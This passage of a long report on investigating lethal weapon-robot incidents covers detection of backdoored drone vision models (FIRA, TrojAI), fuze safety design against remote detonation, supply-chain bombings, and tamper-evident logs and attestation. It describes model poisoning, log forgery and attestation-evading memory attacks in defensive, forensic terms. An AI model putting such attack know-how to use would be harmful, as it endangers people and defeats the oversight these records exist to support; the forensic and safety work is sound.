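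Huang and colleagues tested FIRA on 48 simulated crashes with the PX4 and ArduPilot autopilots, in missions that involved following a target, avoiding obstacles, recognising a location or landing. FIRA correctly identified the model as the cause in 46 cases, or 95.8 percent. In one of the two failures, the radio was too slow to send data on the neurons behind the label that caused the crash. In the other, the drone sent data on more neurons than in a successful test at a lower speed, but the additional neurons behaved normally and hid the signs of poisoning.

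The headline claim is that 5 percent of the neuron groups are enough, but the detailed results for one autopilot version list 70 to 320 groups out of 960, or 7 to 33 percent. They also show how much of the backdoor the partial copies lose:

| Mission | Groups sent, out of 960 | Backdoor success in full model | Backdoor success in partial copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 140–320 | 82% | 14–24% |
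| Avoiding obstacles | 70–140 | 61% | 16–22% |
| Recognising a location | 72–150 | 56% | 14–19% |
| Following a target | 70–140 | 96% | 11–19% |

The partial copies reproduce the backdoor weakly, but usually well enough for the scanner to detect it. In the landing mission, which had the largest number of possible labels, FIRA found only 55 percent of the poisoned ones.

FIRA's 95.8 percent score is weaker evidence than it seems, because a poisoned model caused all 48 crashes. A program that blamed the model every time would have scored 100 percent. The test shows that FIRA can recognise poisoning, but not how often it would wrongly report poisoning after a motor failure, a gust of wind or an accidental error. The 48 cases are also limited in variety, because they combine just four missions, four autopilot versions and three radio speeds.

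Huang and colleagues exclude several other attacks by assuming that the radio link is secure and nobody jams it, that the ground station is free of malicious software, and that nobody runs hostile code on the drone or alters its logs. Investigators of the sentry vehicle could not assume any of this. An intruder who can change the reports sent back could lead FIRA to trace an error to the model when it had another cause. Investigators would therefore have to check the link, the software and the logs separately before using FIRA.

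All the tests took place in simulation, with one type of image-recognition network. FIRA also starts from an abnormal movement, which a lethal error may not produce. A drone that mistakes an ambulance for a tank may fly normally until it fires. Investigators could perhaps trace backwards from the firing command in the same way, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

### Military tests against deception

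The American military has paid for much of this research. DARPA's GARD programme, on protecting AI from deception, supported the tracing work by Shan and colleagues. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research helped to fund FIRA. In 2025 DARPA also began SABER, a programme to build a red team that attacks the AI in battlefield systems, including ground vehicles and drones. The team is meant to use physical objects, electronic warfare and hacking as well as attacks on the model.

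Little public evidence shows how well the target recognition in fielded weapons resists such attacks. Publishing the details would help an enemy, so the most useful results from SABER will probably stay secret, like the cyber assessment of the Triton drone.

More is public about TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It developed and tested ways to tell models with planted backdoors from clean ones. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) names natural weaknesses, which nobody planted, as a primary concern because a detector may flag them as an attack. A positive scan of the sentry vehicle's model would therefore justify examining its training data and suppliers, but would not be enough to conclude that an enemy caused the deaths.

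## Remote detonation and self-destruct functions

Many people fear that an enemy could send a signal that makes a weapon robot's own munitions explode among the troops who operate it, or in a depot. This is very unlikely with a certified military munition before launch, because the parts that keep it safe respond to physical events, such as the jolt of firing, that a radio signal can't produce. It is more plausible with a munition that is already armed, or with an improvised charge on a cheap drone.

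The public may say that a robot was "hacked to explode" after any of four events. An enemy may have sent a false destruct command, or misled the robot into attacking the wrong place, where its munitions worked normally. A supplier may have hidden explosives in the equipment. Or an electrical fault may have fired the weapon without any enemy involvement.

### How a fuze works

The main explosive in a shell or grenade is hard to set off, so the fuze uses a series of charges, starting with a small, sensitive one. In the safe state, a traditional mechanical fuze keeps the sensitive charge behind a barrier or out of line with the others, so the munition should not explode even if that charge goes off. Arming removes the barrier or lines up the charges. Firing sets off the first charge when the munition hits something, a timer runs out or a sensor detects the target.

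Many newer electronic fuzes have no barrier. They contain only less sensitive explosives, and their detonator needs a strong pulse of high-voltage electricity. In the safe state, open switches keep power from the firing circuit. According to *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012), such a fuze generally needs at least three of these switches. At least one must be dynamic, meaning it passes energy only while it keeps switching on and off. If it sticks in either position, the fuze cannot arm.

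Redington (2024) explains in *Proving Fuze Safety* that fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on a single safety mechanism and tended to go off by accident. During the Second World War, designers began to require two independent physical conditions for arming. The American standard MIL-STD-1316 still contains this rule. Its revision E (copy hosted by Integrated Publishing) requires at least two independent safety features, each of which must prevent unintentional arming. Different physical conditions must release them, and at least one feature must respond to something that happens after the munition starts moving or leaves the launcher.

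The grenades in the sentry vehicle's launcher, for example, typically have a fuze that arms only in response to both the sudden acceleration of firing and the spin from the grooved barrel. A grenade that falls off a truck gets a jolt but no rapid spin, so it doesn't arm. The fuze must also delay arming until the grenade is a safe distance away, and it must be impossible to arm by hand once assembled.

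### How safe is safe enough

The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E* sets limits on how often the safety system may fail, and Redington gives the same figures for the current revision F, from 2017:

| Phase | Accidental arming | Accidental explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the arming sequence starts, including storage and transport | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From then until the munition leaves the barrel or tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
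| From there to a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

Engineers check these limits with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident. If an accident requires two independent failures with probabilities A and B, its probability is A × B. If either failure is enough, the probability is A + B − A × B.

Suppose each of two safety features fails in one fuze in a thousand, and a computer program gives the order to fire. Redington, who works in the US Army's fuze division, explains that analysts may simply assume that the program fails every time, as long as the other parts keep the result within the limit. Here they do, just:

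1 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

This assumption also covers a hacker who can only make the program send the command to fire, because the calculation already treats the program as always wrong.

The multiplication is valid only if the two features fail independently. If a single cause, such as a damaged circuit board, disables both in one fuze in 10,000, the probability becomes

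0.0001 + 0.000001 − 0.0000000001 ≈ 0.000101,

which is about 100 times the limit. Slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association, therefore define independence strictly. The failure or subversion of one feature must leave the others working, and a designer can't count velocity and acceleration as two different conditions.

These rates describe accidents, so they do not mean that an attacker would succeed once in a million attempts. An attacker who found a way past every safety feature might succeed every time. The case against remote detonation therefore depends on what an attacker's signals can reach.

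### What software can reach

The robot's software can normally aim the weapon and order it to fire. It may also set the fuze before launch, such as the height at which a shell bursts, but it should not be able to remove the safety features. Janow, who then headed the Army's fuze management office, described a requirement to isolate control of these features from everything else the munition does. If designers can't isolate it, the other components involved, including software, count as part of the fuze and have to meet the same standard.

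NDIA's *Fuze Safety Design Quiz* describes a failed design in which the munition's guidance computer sends the fuze a report that it has measured a strong acceleration for eight seconds. This isn't a valid condition for arming, because the fuze has not sensed the acceleration itself. The rule also matters for security, since an intruder in the guidance computer could falsify the report but could not make a crated munition accelerate.

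The quiz also rejects a launch signal as a condition for arming. Revision E had allowed one if it irreversibly committed the munition to launch. The later rule looks safer against hacking, because an attacker can forge a signal more easily than a launch.

Electronic fuzes contain chips, which could in principle give an attacker a way in. Hughes (2011), in *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices*, lists the precautions American designers must take:

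- Nobody may be able to reprogram a chip that implements a safety feature.
- If every safety feature uses chips, at least two must use different kinds, so that one flaw is less likely to defeat both.
- Designers have to disclose every function of a chip, including those the fuze does not use.
- The chips should receive power as late in the launch as practical, because an electronic fuze without power is safe.
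- The shortest arming delay that the hardware allows should be as long as practical, which limits the harm a wrong setting can do.

Northrop Grumman's *Electronic Fuzes Advance Modern Weapon Systems* presents electronic fuzes as resistant to hacking because they cannot be reprogrammed and have no internet or wireless connection. This is a manufacturer's claim about its own kind of product, though it agrees with the public rules. These features do not protect the computer that orders the weapon to fire, and preventing reprogramming does not help if somebody sabotaged the chip before delivery.

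An intruder in the sentry vehicle's computer could therefore probably not make the grenades explode in the magazine, but might be able to turn the launcher towards the base and fire it. The launch would arm the fuzes as designed, so although they protect people standing next to the vehicle, they would not protect people in front of the barrel.

### From the depot to the target

A certified munition in storage is the hardest to set off from a distance. Its fuze has not sensed a launch and, if electronic, normally has no power. Fire, rough handling and on-site sabotage are more realistic dangers. Transport adds vibration and falls. Under MIL-STD-1316, designers should avoid safety features that respond to conditions a munition may meet before launch.

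Hacking becomes more dangerous once the crew loads the munition and switches on the robot, because a false command could then fire the munition. After the munition arms in flight, its physical safety features no longer prevent an explosion. Detonation then depends only on a firing signal, which may come from a sensor, a timer or the operator. During the final approach, a decoy can trigger the target sensor at the wrong moment.

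An exploding drone that can return may fly back to its own troops with its fuze already armed if it finds no target. Northrop Grumman points out that an electronic fuze becomes safe again when it loses power, but a mechanical fuze stays armed even if the munition fails to explode. Soldiers who recover a crashed drone therefore need to know which kind of fuze it carries.

### Self-destruct and command-destruct

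Some weapons can destroy themselves so that civilians don't come across unexploded munitions and enemies can't study drones that land intact. Many self-destruct functions use a timer instead of a radio signal, so an attacker has no command to forge. Another solution is to disable the munition without destroying it. Janow describes a requirement for electrically fired fuzes to drain their firing energy after their working life ends or if they fail.

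A command-destruct function responds to an order from the ground. It is common in flight tests, where a missile that goes off course could hit a town. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which American test ranges use, covers systems that act on command, when a fail-safe detects a problem, or when part of the vehicle breaks off. It also covers autonomous systems, in which an onboard unit determines when to end the flight. The standard includes parachutes and fuel shutoff valves as well as destruct charges, so a false command might bring a vehicle down without setting off its warhead.

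Older receivers respond to combinations of tones, which do not identify the sender. Newer receivers accept digital messages, and designers can have them authenticate these messages like any other order to a robot. Designers can also require one message to arm the destruct charge and another to fire it. Neither measure protects against an enemy who steals the authentication key or gets into the control station.

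Other destruct systems work without a command. If a robot is set to destroy itself whenever it loses its link, jamming alone might make it self-destruct. An autonomous unit that relies on the vehicle's position may make the wrong decision if its navigation signals are false. An investigator therefore has to know how the crew configured the function on the day of the incident.

The US Air Force faced this problem with nuclear missiles. Test missiles usually carried a command-destruct charge, but Strategic Air Command refused to install one on its operational missiles. According to the journalist Eric Schlosser, quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, the command feared that the Soviets might learn to blow up all the missiles in flight. Frankel (1990) argued in *Aborting unauthorized launches of nuclear-armed ballistic missiles through postlaunch destruction* that a country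 could secure such a system against enemy use, and that it would provide a safeguard after an accidental or unauthorised launch.

The disagreement was partly about cryptography and partly about which mistake would be worse. A country may lose its whole nuclear force, and with it the ability to deter an attack, if someone steals the destruct key. Without a destruct function, a missile launched by accident may destroy a city because nobody can stop it. Losing a few weapon robots is usually easier to accept than an attack on the wrong people, so a destruct function is easier to justify for them. Giving each robot its own key would also prevent someone who stole one key from destroying the whole fleet.

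### Improvised charges and remotely controlled fuzes

The strongest arguments against remote detonation apply to munitions that a safety board has reviewed. Soldiers and volunteer workshops also attach explosives to small commercial drones, often with homemade firing circuits. Some add pins or timers for safety, but a board may not have checked that these work independently.

In the worst designs, a single electronic switch may separate the battery from the detonator, and the electronics that receive radio commands may control that switch. A false command, a software defect or a stray current could then set off the charge. With a certified fuze, several unrelated parts would have to fail first. No public figures show how often improvised charges have gone off too early, or why, so how much the risk differs is uncertain. Investigators cannot apply the failure rates in MIL-STD-1316 to improvised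 charges.

Armies are trying to certify munitions for small drones quickly. *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026) cites a July 2025 Pentagon memorandum that promised cheap, expendable drones to every squad and gave weapons safety boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm small drones. The deadline does not lower the safety standard, but it leaves less time to look for a hidden cause that could disable two safety features together.

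Drones also create a technical problem for fuze designers, because a quadcopter's gentle takeoff doesn't jolt the fuze as firing from a gun would. The operator may also want to arm the charge only near the target, and to make it safe again if the drone returns. Arming may therefore have to depend partly on a radio command. American fuze specialists have written new guidance on remotely controlled fuzes for lethal drones, and Ostar-Exel and Picinic reported that NATO planned to ratify a related standard in September 2026.

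If radio commands help to arm a fuze, an attacker may be able to access an arming step that was inaccessible in older fuzes. The fuze can also require a physical condition, such as a minimum distance from the launch point, but its safety still depends partly on the security of the command link. Fuze engineers have decades of experience with vibration, heat and static electricity but much less with hostile messages, so certified designs seem most likely to fail in how they handle such messages.

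### Explosives planted by a supplier

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah exploded. Two-way radios exploded the next day. Charter 97 (2024), citing Reuters, puts the toll at 39 dead and about 3,400 injured. The dead included a nine-year-old. Hezbollah blamed Israel. Two months later, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged that he had approved the operation.

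After the first reports, it still seemed possible that hackers had made ordinary pager batteries overheat. Kyle Wiens, who heads a repair company that has studied battery explosions, said in 404 Media that a battery alone could not have hurt anyone except the person carrying it. The security expert Bruce Schneier at first said the blasts seemed large for an overloaded battery, and after the radios exploded he called the operation "clearly a physical supply chain attack" (Schneier (2024), in *Remotely Exploding Pagers*). A Lebanese source later told Reuters that each pager's battery contained six grams of plastic explosive between its two cells.

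Officials said that a message which appeared to come from Hezbollah's leadership set off the charges in the pagers, according to ASIS International's *Exploding Pager Attack Puts Spotlight on Tampering Along the Supply Chain*. This was remote detonation, but the attackers did not need to defeat a certified fuze because they had planted the explosives and designed the firing mechanism themselves. Gold Apollo, the Taiwanese firm whose brand was on the pagers, may not have known about the tampering. Its founder said he had nothing to do with how the pagers reached Hezbollah, Fortune (2024) reported.

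Someone could do the same to a weapon robot by hiding a charge in a replacement battery or control unit. The robot's own munitions and software might have no faults. If enough of the robot survived to show that the explosion began in a part not designed to contain explosives, that would be strong evidence of a hidden charge.

In February 2025, Russian sources reported a similar plot against drone operators, this time using the video goggles that show them the drone's camera feed. Euromaidan Press (2025) cites a Russian Telegram channel's claim that goggles had exploded in several regions and injured at least eight operators. Volunteer organisations had delivered about 80 sets as humanitarian aid, all apparently from one anonymous donor. Other Russian sources claimed that the plot was discovered before any goggles exploded, so the injury count is doubtful.

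The War Zone's *Explosive-Laden Goggles Sent To Russian FPV Drone Operators* relays a report that the goggles exploded when the user switched them on, and that the condition of some boxes had made people suspicious. If that is right, nobody sent a signal to detonate them. A Ukrainian military intelligence source claimed the operation and said that Russian volunteers had cooperated, but the Russian report described the volunteers as unwitting. The Kyiv Independent could not verify the source's claims. It seems fairly well supported that rigged goggles existed, but it is unclear who knowingly delivered them and how many exploded.

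### An accidental firing on USS Forrestal

On 29 July 1967, aircraft on the American carrier USS Forrestal were preparing to attack targets in North Vietnam. As an F-4 pilot switched from external to internal power, several electrical malfunctions ignited a rocket under the wing. It flew across the deck and hit another aircraft, whose fuel caught fire. *USS Forrestal Disaster, 29 July 1967* (Cox, 2017) reports that the fire and the explosions that followed killed 134 people and injured 161.

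By design, six safeguards had to fail or be open before the rocket could fire. The In Compliance Magazine article *Was it the Radar?* describes how crews had weakened two of them to launch aircraft faster. They connected the rocket's firing cable early, instead of at the catapult just before take-off as the procedure required. They also often removed a safety pin too soon, and the wind on deck sometimes blew the pin out. The same pressure to hurry undermined two safeguards that had looked independent in the design.

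The heat of the fire then set off old bombs on the deck. The first exploded 94 seconds after the fire began, while crews expected bombs of the newer type to survive for about ten minutes. A later analysis found that at least nine bombs exploded, including eight old ones. A fuze can't protect a bomb from heat. If a weapon robot's battery burned next to its ammunition, the resulting explosion might look like remote detonation even though no signal had reached the fuze.

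Several engineering books later blamed the carrier's radar for igniting the rocket, and a 1995 NASA handbook repeated the story, but the Navy's investigators had found a fault in the fighter's electrical system. An invisible outside signal was apparently a more memorable explanation than a power switch and a missing pin, and hacking may appeal for the same reason today.

The disaster led the Navy to set up a board to review the safety of explosives in weapons. An American standard for rocket ignition, also available from Integrated Publishing, now allows at most one safety failure in a million before the arming sequence starts. It requires that radio energy and static electricity do not set off the system. If a newer rocket fires unexpectedly, an electrical accident is therefore a less likely cause than it was in 1967, but only if the crew has kept the safeguards in place.

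### The public record

*Hands-Off Weaponry Requires Hands-On Planning*, by Duke University students Sherman and Jordan-Zoob, contains the clearest warning about remote detonation, that "militias might trick bombs into self-detonating" as weapons become more autonomous. The paper gives no example and does not explain how this would work. The warning appears in a passage on fooling image recognition, so the students may have had a false target in mind.

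The warning is reasonable for an armed munition in flight. Armies have long had transmitters that protect troops by making incoming shells explode early, such as the US Army's Shortstop system from the 1990s. These transmitters work against shells that use a radio sensor to measure their distance to the ground. A similar trick could work on a learned model that controls when an exploding drone detonates. To set off an unarmed bomb in a depot, however, an attacker would have to get past safety features designed to ignore such signals.

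There is no publicly confirmed case of an enemy remotely triggering a military robot's own explosive charge. The pagers were not robots, and their explosives came from the attacker. The drones that strayed into the Baltic states carried their own charges, but there is no evidence that anyone detonated them by remote command. The lack of a confirmed case is only moderate evidence against the possibility, because an army might keep such an attack secret and an explosion can destroy the proof. For certified munitions, the fuze design is a stronger reason to doubt that an enemy triggered the charge before launch. That reason doesn't apply to improvised charges, so an investigator should take the possibility more seriously with them.

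An enemy who wants a robot to kill its own side would probably do better to misdirect it than to attack its fuze. Vignard describes a scenario in which an adversary turns an autonomous weapon against the forces that deployed it. Besides killing people, the attack would destroy trust in the weapon, and the army might have to withdraw every weapon of that type until investigators established whether a malfunction, human error or an enemy was responsible.

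## What evidence survives

The sentry vehicle is still standing at the edge of the base, so investigators can read its memory, take it apart and compare it with other vehicles of the same class. An exploding drone would probably have left them less evidence, since such drones usually destroy their own computers. But the vehicle's records may have gaps, and an intruder could have edited them.

### What investigators can collect

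The vehicle's log may contain sensor readings, calculated positions, the labels it gave to people, the orders it received and the commands it sent to the launcher. Investigators can use these entries to find where the error began. If the software loaded a map from the previous evening and treated it as current, they have probably found a software defect. If the launcher pointed in a direction that no command specified, a broken part is more likely. *Who Watches the New Watchmen?* (Mantas and Patsakis, 2021), a review of drone forensics, points out that battery and signal statistics can also indicate a malfunction. The log helps investigators identify false navigation signals mainly if it also contains the motion sensors' readings to compare them with.

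The control station's records show what the operator saw and did, so they are the best evidence of operator error. They can also reveal a compromise. If the vehicle's log contains an order that the station has no record of sending, either the order came from elsewhere or one of the records is wrong. If both contain the order, either the operator or an intruder in the station may have sent it. According to Mantas and Patsakis, the station holds most of the flight data, and investigators can often link it to a person. Phones, memory cards and the manufacturer's servers may hold further copies.

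Radio recordings from other receivers in the area can reveal jamming, spoofing or a forged order, but they reveal little about software defects or broken parts. Someone who hacked the vehicle cannot alter these recordings from inside its systems, but often nobody was recording.

Storage chips keep their contents without power, and technicians can sometimes read them even when the rest of the computer is broken. The chips may hold the installed program, the settings and the learned model, which investigators can compare with the official versions to look for tampering. An encrypted chip may be unreadable, though, if the explosion destroyed the part that held the key. Working memory, where a running program keeps its current data, loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so restarting the sentry vehicle may erase the only trace of an attack.

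Wreckage is the best evidence of hardware faults, as the sheared pins at Lohatla showed. Investigators can also find a hidden charge or a damaged antenna cable in it. But after a fire, it may be hard to tell whether a part broke before the accident or because of it.

Witnesses may know things that no sensor recorded, such as why the patrol changed its route or whether the operator's screen froze. They can also mistake the order of events that took only seconds, and some may fear blame. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident in which volunteers playing investigators interviewed the exoskeleton's wearer and the witnesses, then considered their accounts alongside the robot's log. Doing the same after a shooting would help investigators correct witnesses' timing from the log and learn from witnesses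 what its entries meant.

Investigators can also test other machines that run the same software. If another sentry vehicle makes the same mistake with the same inputs and settings, a fault unique to the first vehicle becomes less likely. If it doesn't, investigators can look for differences in the two vehicles' parts, code and settings.

### Why records are incomplete

A robot can produce more data than it can keep. *RVPLAYER* (Choi, Cheng and Zhang, 2022), a paper on replaying robot accidents in a simulator, reports that full logging would take 13.82 gigabytes a day on a PX4 drone and 5.30 on ArduPilot, excluding video and sound. A 32-gigabyte memory card would fill up in a little over two days with PX4, or six with ArduPilot, after which the autopilot deletes log entries to make room.

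The loss of old log entries can help an attacker who acts long before the damage appears. Choi and colleagues describe an attack in which somebody changes one control setting by radio. The drone makes its usual deliveries for several days, then crashes when it has to turn sharply in a strong wind. By then, the entry that recorded the change may be gone.

Many log entries never reach the memory card. An autopilot has to finish each round of control calculations on time, often hundreds of times a second, or the drone may become unstable. Writing the log has low priority, so the computer skips it when time is short. In one real flight with detailed logging switched on, a drone with a slow processor lost 85.6 percent of log events. A military robot with a faster computer may lose far fewer. But losses are likely to be greatest when the computer is busiest, which may be when something is going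 wrong. Gaps in a log are therefore poor evidence that somebody deleted entries.

A vehicle can save storage space by recording in detail only when it moves in a way that a model of its physics did not predict. In the delivery drone example, this cut the log from 4.04 to 0.17 gigabytes a day. It would probably help less with the sentry vehicle, because that vehicle could mislabel a patrol while standing still.

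Recording can also disturb the robot. According to *ros2probe* (2026), the standard recording tools for ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software, join the robot's internal communications as additional participants and so affect the system they measure. The American commanders who left their Patriot data recorders unused in 1991 feared a more serious disturbance.

The warhead may destroy whatever the robot recorded, as the explosion at Auvere seems to have done. Cheap drones may have recorded little to begin with. Mantas and Patsakis note that simple radio-controlled aircraft, which depend entirely on the pilot, offer no useful digital evidence. For a more capable drone, the best surviving record may be what it transmitted before impact, which is why FIRA sends back parts of the learned model during the flight.

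If the robot comes down in enemy territory, the enemy gets the wreckage. It can study the memory chips, publish only the log entries that suit it, or alter entries before publishing them. The robot's owner may be able to check published entries against the control station's records, but outsiders usually can't.

The owner may also withhold evidence, because a detailed log can reveal the sensors' range, the radio's frequencies and when the software permits fire. Even the British investigators of the Tornado's loss had trouble getting usable technical data from their American allies. Manufacturers of commercial drones may also make evidence hard to access. Researchers had to write their own tool to read the encrypted flight records of one drone from the Chinese manufacturer DJI, and Mantas and Patsakis warn that such tools may stop working with later models.

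### Falsified logs and chains of hashes

An intruder with full control of the vehicle's computer can edit its log like any other file. They might delete the order that redrew the firing zone, or insert one that seems to come from the operator. A manufacturer or commander who fears blame may have the same access.

A chain of hashes can expose such changes. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short number called a hash. The same data always produce the same hash, and even a tiny change produces a different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. In a chain, the computer calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all the earlier entries.

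Suppose the sentry vehicle records how long its link was down, how old the map it then loaded was, and how many grenades it fired. A toy hash function is enough to show the principle:

new hash = remainder of (31 × previous hash + entry) ÷ 97

The chain starts from zero, and the first hash is 11. The second hash is 74, the remainder when 31 × 11 + 24 = 365 is divided by 97. The third is 67, the remainder when 31 × 74 + 4 = 2,298 is divided by 97. The vehicle sends this last hash to headquarters. Later, somebody tries to hide that the map was old by changing its recorded age from 24 hours to one.

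| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Altered value | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link down (seconds) | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Age of map (hours) | 24 | 74 | 1 | 51 |
| Grenades fired | 4 | 67 | 4 | 33 |

If the forger leaves the old hashes in place, the second entry no longer matches its hash. If the forger recalculates them, the log looks consistent, but its final hash is 33, while headquarters has 67. With only 97 possible hashes, a forger could easily find other false entries that give a final hash of 67. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so finding such entries is practically impossible.

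The copy at headquarters is essential. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a similar log for software that screens genetic designs, explains that someone with full control can rewrite a plain chain from any point and recalculate the rest. They can also cut off the end. In the example, the first two entries, ending in 74, form a valid log with no record of the shooting. Headquarters should therefore keep the number of entries as well as the last hash.

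The logs of a vehicle that is often out of contact need additional protection. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey start with a secret key that the machine shares with a trusted computer. The machine uses the key to calculate an authentication code for a log entry, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over after entry 100 finds the key for entry 101 but can't recover earlier keys, because the hash can't be reversed. The intruder can therefore delete earlier entries but can't forge replacements. The trusted computer can calculate every key from the first, so it will detect the deletion at the next contact.

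This does not protect entries the machine writes after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what goes into the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a recent design for recording the actions of AI agents, has the same limit. Sending each entry to headquarters immediately would preserve those from before the takeover, but the intruder would still control the later ones.

The computer also protects each log entry only after a short delay, and an intruder who gains full control within that time can remove the traces of the break-in. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a logger that protects each entry immediately, inside the core of the operating system. In the paper's tests, Nitro lost almost no entries, while other loggers lost 31 to 98 percent under the same conditions. Those tests ran on a machine with 36 logical processor cores,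 so they don't show how well Nitro would work on a small drone.

A power cut or a worn memory chip can damage an entry, so a break in the chain does not prove that somebody tampered with the log. The entries can also be false even if the chain is unbroken. If a spoofer shifts the sentry vehicle's apparent position by 60 metres, the log will record the wrong position and the chain will remain intact. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) makes the same point about the security features of ROS 2, which protect messages between a robot's programs but don't establish that the data match the physical world. The log may also omit something important. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which deals with robots controlled by language models, tests its log against deletion, insertion and reordering, but notes that this does not guarantee that the robot recorded every event.

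### Secure start-up and attestation

Investigators also need to know which software the vehicle was running when it fired. An intruder may have restored the official version after the shooting, so finding it on the vehicle the next morning is not enough. Secure start-up and attestation can provide evidence from the time of the shooting.

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334* (2023), a description of attestation from the internet's main standards body, explain how each program can check the next one during start-up. On the sentry vehicle, the process might work like this:

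1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a small program from memory that nobody can rewrite.
2. That program calculates the hash of the bootloader, which will load the operating system, and stores the hash where the bootloader can't change it.
3. The bootloader does the same for the core of the operating system, which can then do it for the targeting software and the learned model. With secure start-up, each stage also refuses to run a program without a valid signature.
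4. The control station sends the vehicle a new random number.
5. A protected part of the vehicle's computer signs the random number and the stored hashes with a secret key that other programs can't read.
6. The station checks the signature and the number, then compares the hashes with reference values from the developer.

The random number prevents an intruder from resending a genuine report from an earlier day. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks* (2025) stresses that the secret key has to be accessible only to the trusted attestation code. Anyone who stole the key could sign false reports. Attestation can also work for large groups of robots. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a scheme for swarms of up to a million devices.

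A matching report from the evening of the shooting, if the control station saved one, is strong evidence that the vehicle started with the official software. It practically rules out an altered targeting program at start-up, unless the attacker had stolen the key or sabotaged the protected hardware. It does not rule out a defect in the official software or sabotage before the developer signed it, including poisoned training data. A model that keeps learning during a mission soon no longer matches any reference hash.

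A matching hash also doesn't rule out a broken part, an operator's mistake, a forged order or false signals to the sensors. It may not rule out changed settings either, because the report covers only what the designers chose to include. The firing zone changes too often for the developer to supply a reference hash, but the base staff could record one each time they approve a new zone. A later change would then cause a mismatch.

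Some attacks change only the working memory of a running program. Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2024) distinguish two kinds in *SoK*, a survey of these attacks and the defences against them. In one, the attacker exploits a memory flaw to make the program run pieces of its own code in an order its developers never intended. In the other, the attacker changes only a value, such as a counter or a condition, so that the program follows a permitted path at the wrong time. The installed code stays the same in both cases, so its hash still matches.

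A newer method, control-flow attestation, records the path a program takes through its code and signs the record. Investigators could then see, for example, that the launcher program had skipped a check. If the attacker changed only a value, investigators would also have to work out whether the path made sense in the situation. The records can be too large for a small computer to store and send. Ammar and colleagues add that not every design ensures that the record reaches the control station when the robot is compromised.

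### A flight recorder for robots

Airliners carry flight recorders so that investigators don't have to depend on whatever the aircraft's computers happened to save. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed a similar recorder for robots. It would continuously store sensor readings and internal state data to help establish why an accident happened and who was responsible.

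*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a draft standard. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot. The format has fields for camera pictures, sensor readings, battery level, network status, and the robot's decisions with the reasons for them. When the storage is full, new records replace the oldest.

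Some of these fields would help investigators tell the possible causes apart. The recorder can store the position the software requested for each motor and the position the motor reached. If the software commanded the sentry vehicle's launcher to point north but it pointed east, investigators should examine the motor and gears. If the launcher moved to the commanded position, they should examine the software and its inputs. The recorder also logs the robot's time alongside its own, which might expose a timing error like the Patriot's.

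The draft would need considerable changes for a weapon. It covers robots that interact socially with people. It doesn't cover the recorder's hardware, so it doesn't require a case that can survive an explosion. The fields for sensors, motors and decisions are all optional. Each record has a non-cryptographic checksum, which can detect accidental damage but not competent forgery. To detect forgery, designers could add a chain of hashes and regularly send the latest hash to the control station.

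American military policy does not explicitly require such a recorder. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires auditable data sources, and further data collection after a weapon's initial operational tests, as the Pentagon's test office directs. Before a weapon is fielded, officials must also verify that somebody is monitoring its surroundings, data inputs and use for changes that could contribute to failures. But the directive doesn't list what a weapon must record during an attack, or how long anyone must keep the records. Individual programmes may have stricter requirements that are not public.

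Congress may add more specific rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to keep records of "target selection data and logic", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also create a central collection of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. After a death, this could help investigators notice that several vehicles had made the same mistake earlier. The draft would also give more work to the Pentagon's test office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

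Recording the "logic" of target selection is easy for written rules but hard for a learned model. The most useful substitute would probably be the exact version of the model, the images it received, and the labels and confidence scores it produced. Investigators could then at least rerun the same images through the same model.

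## Tracing the cause by replay and code analysis

Investigators who have a weapon robot's log and software can try to reproduce the error by replaying the recorded inputs, usually in a simulator. If the sentry vehicle's launcher fires again, they can change one detail of that night and see whether it still fires. They have some work to do before they can trust the result.

### The order of the work

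A technical investigation of the sentry vehicle could go through six steps.

1. Preserve the evidence. After making the launcher safe, technicians copy the working memory before anyone cuts the power, then copy the storage chips and work only on the copies. They measure the angle of the thermal imager before they unscrew it, because removing it would destroy the best evidence of a misaligned mount.
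2. Compare the software with the approved version. This covers the settings and the learned model as well as the programs, and any attestation report from that evening. A comparison with the version from before the update also gives a list of everything that changed nine days earlier.
3. Rebuild the timeline from the logs of the vehicle and the control station, radio recordings and witnesses.
4. Replay the recorded inputs and check whether the launcher fires at the same moment and in the same direction.
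5. Change one factor at a time and replay again.
6. Trace the error to a line of code, a setting, a part or a signal, and confirm it by other means, such as measuring the part.

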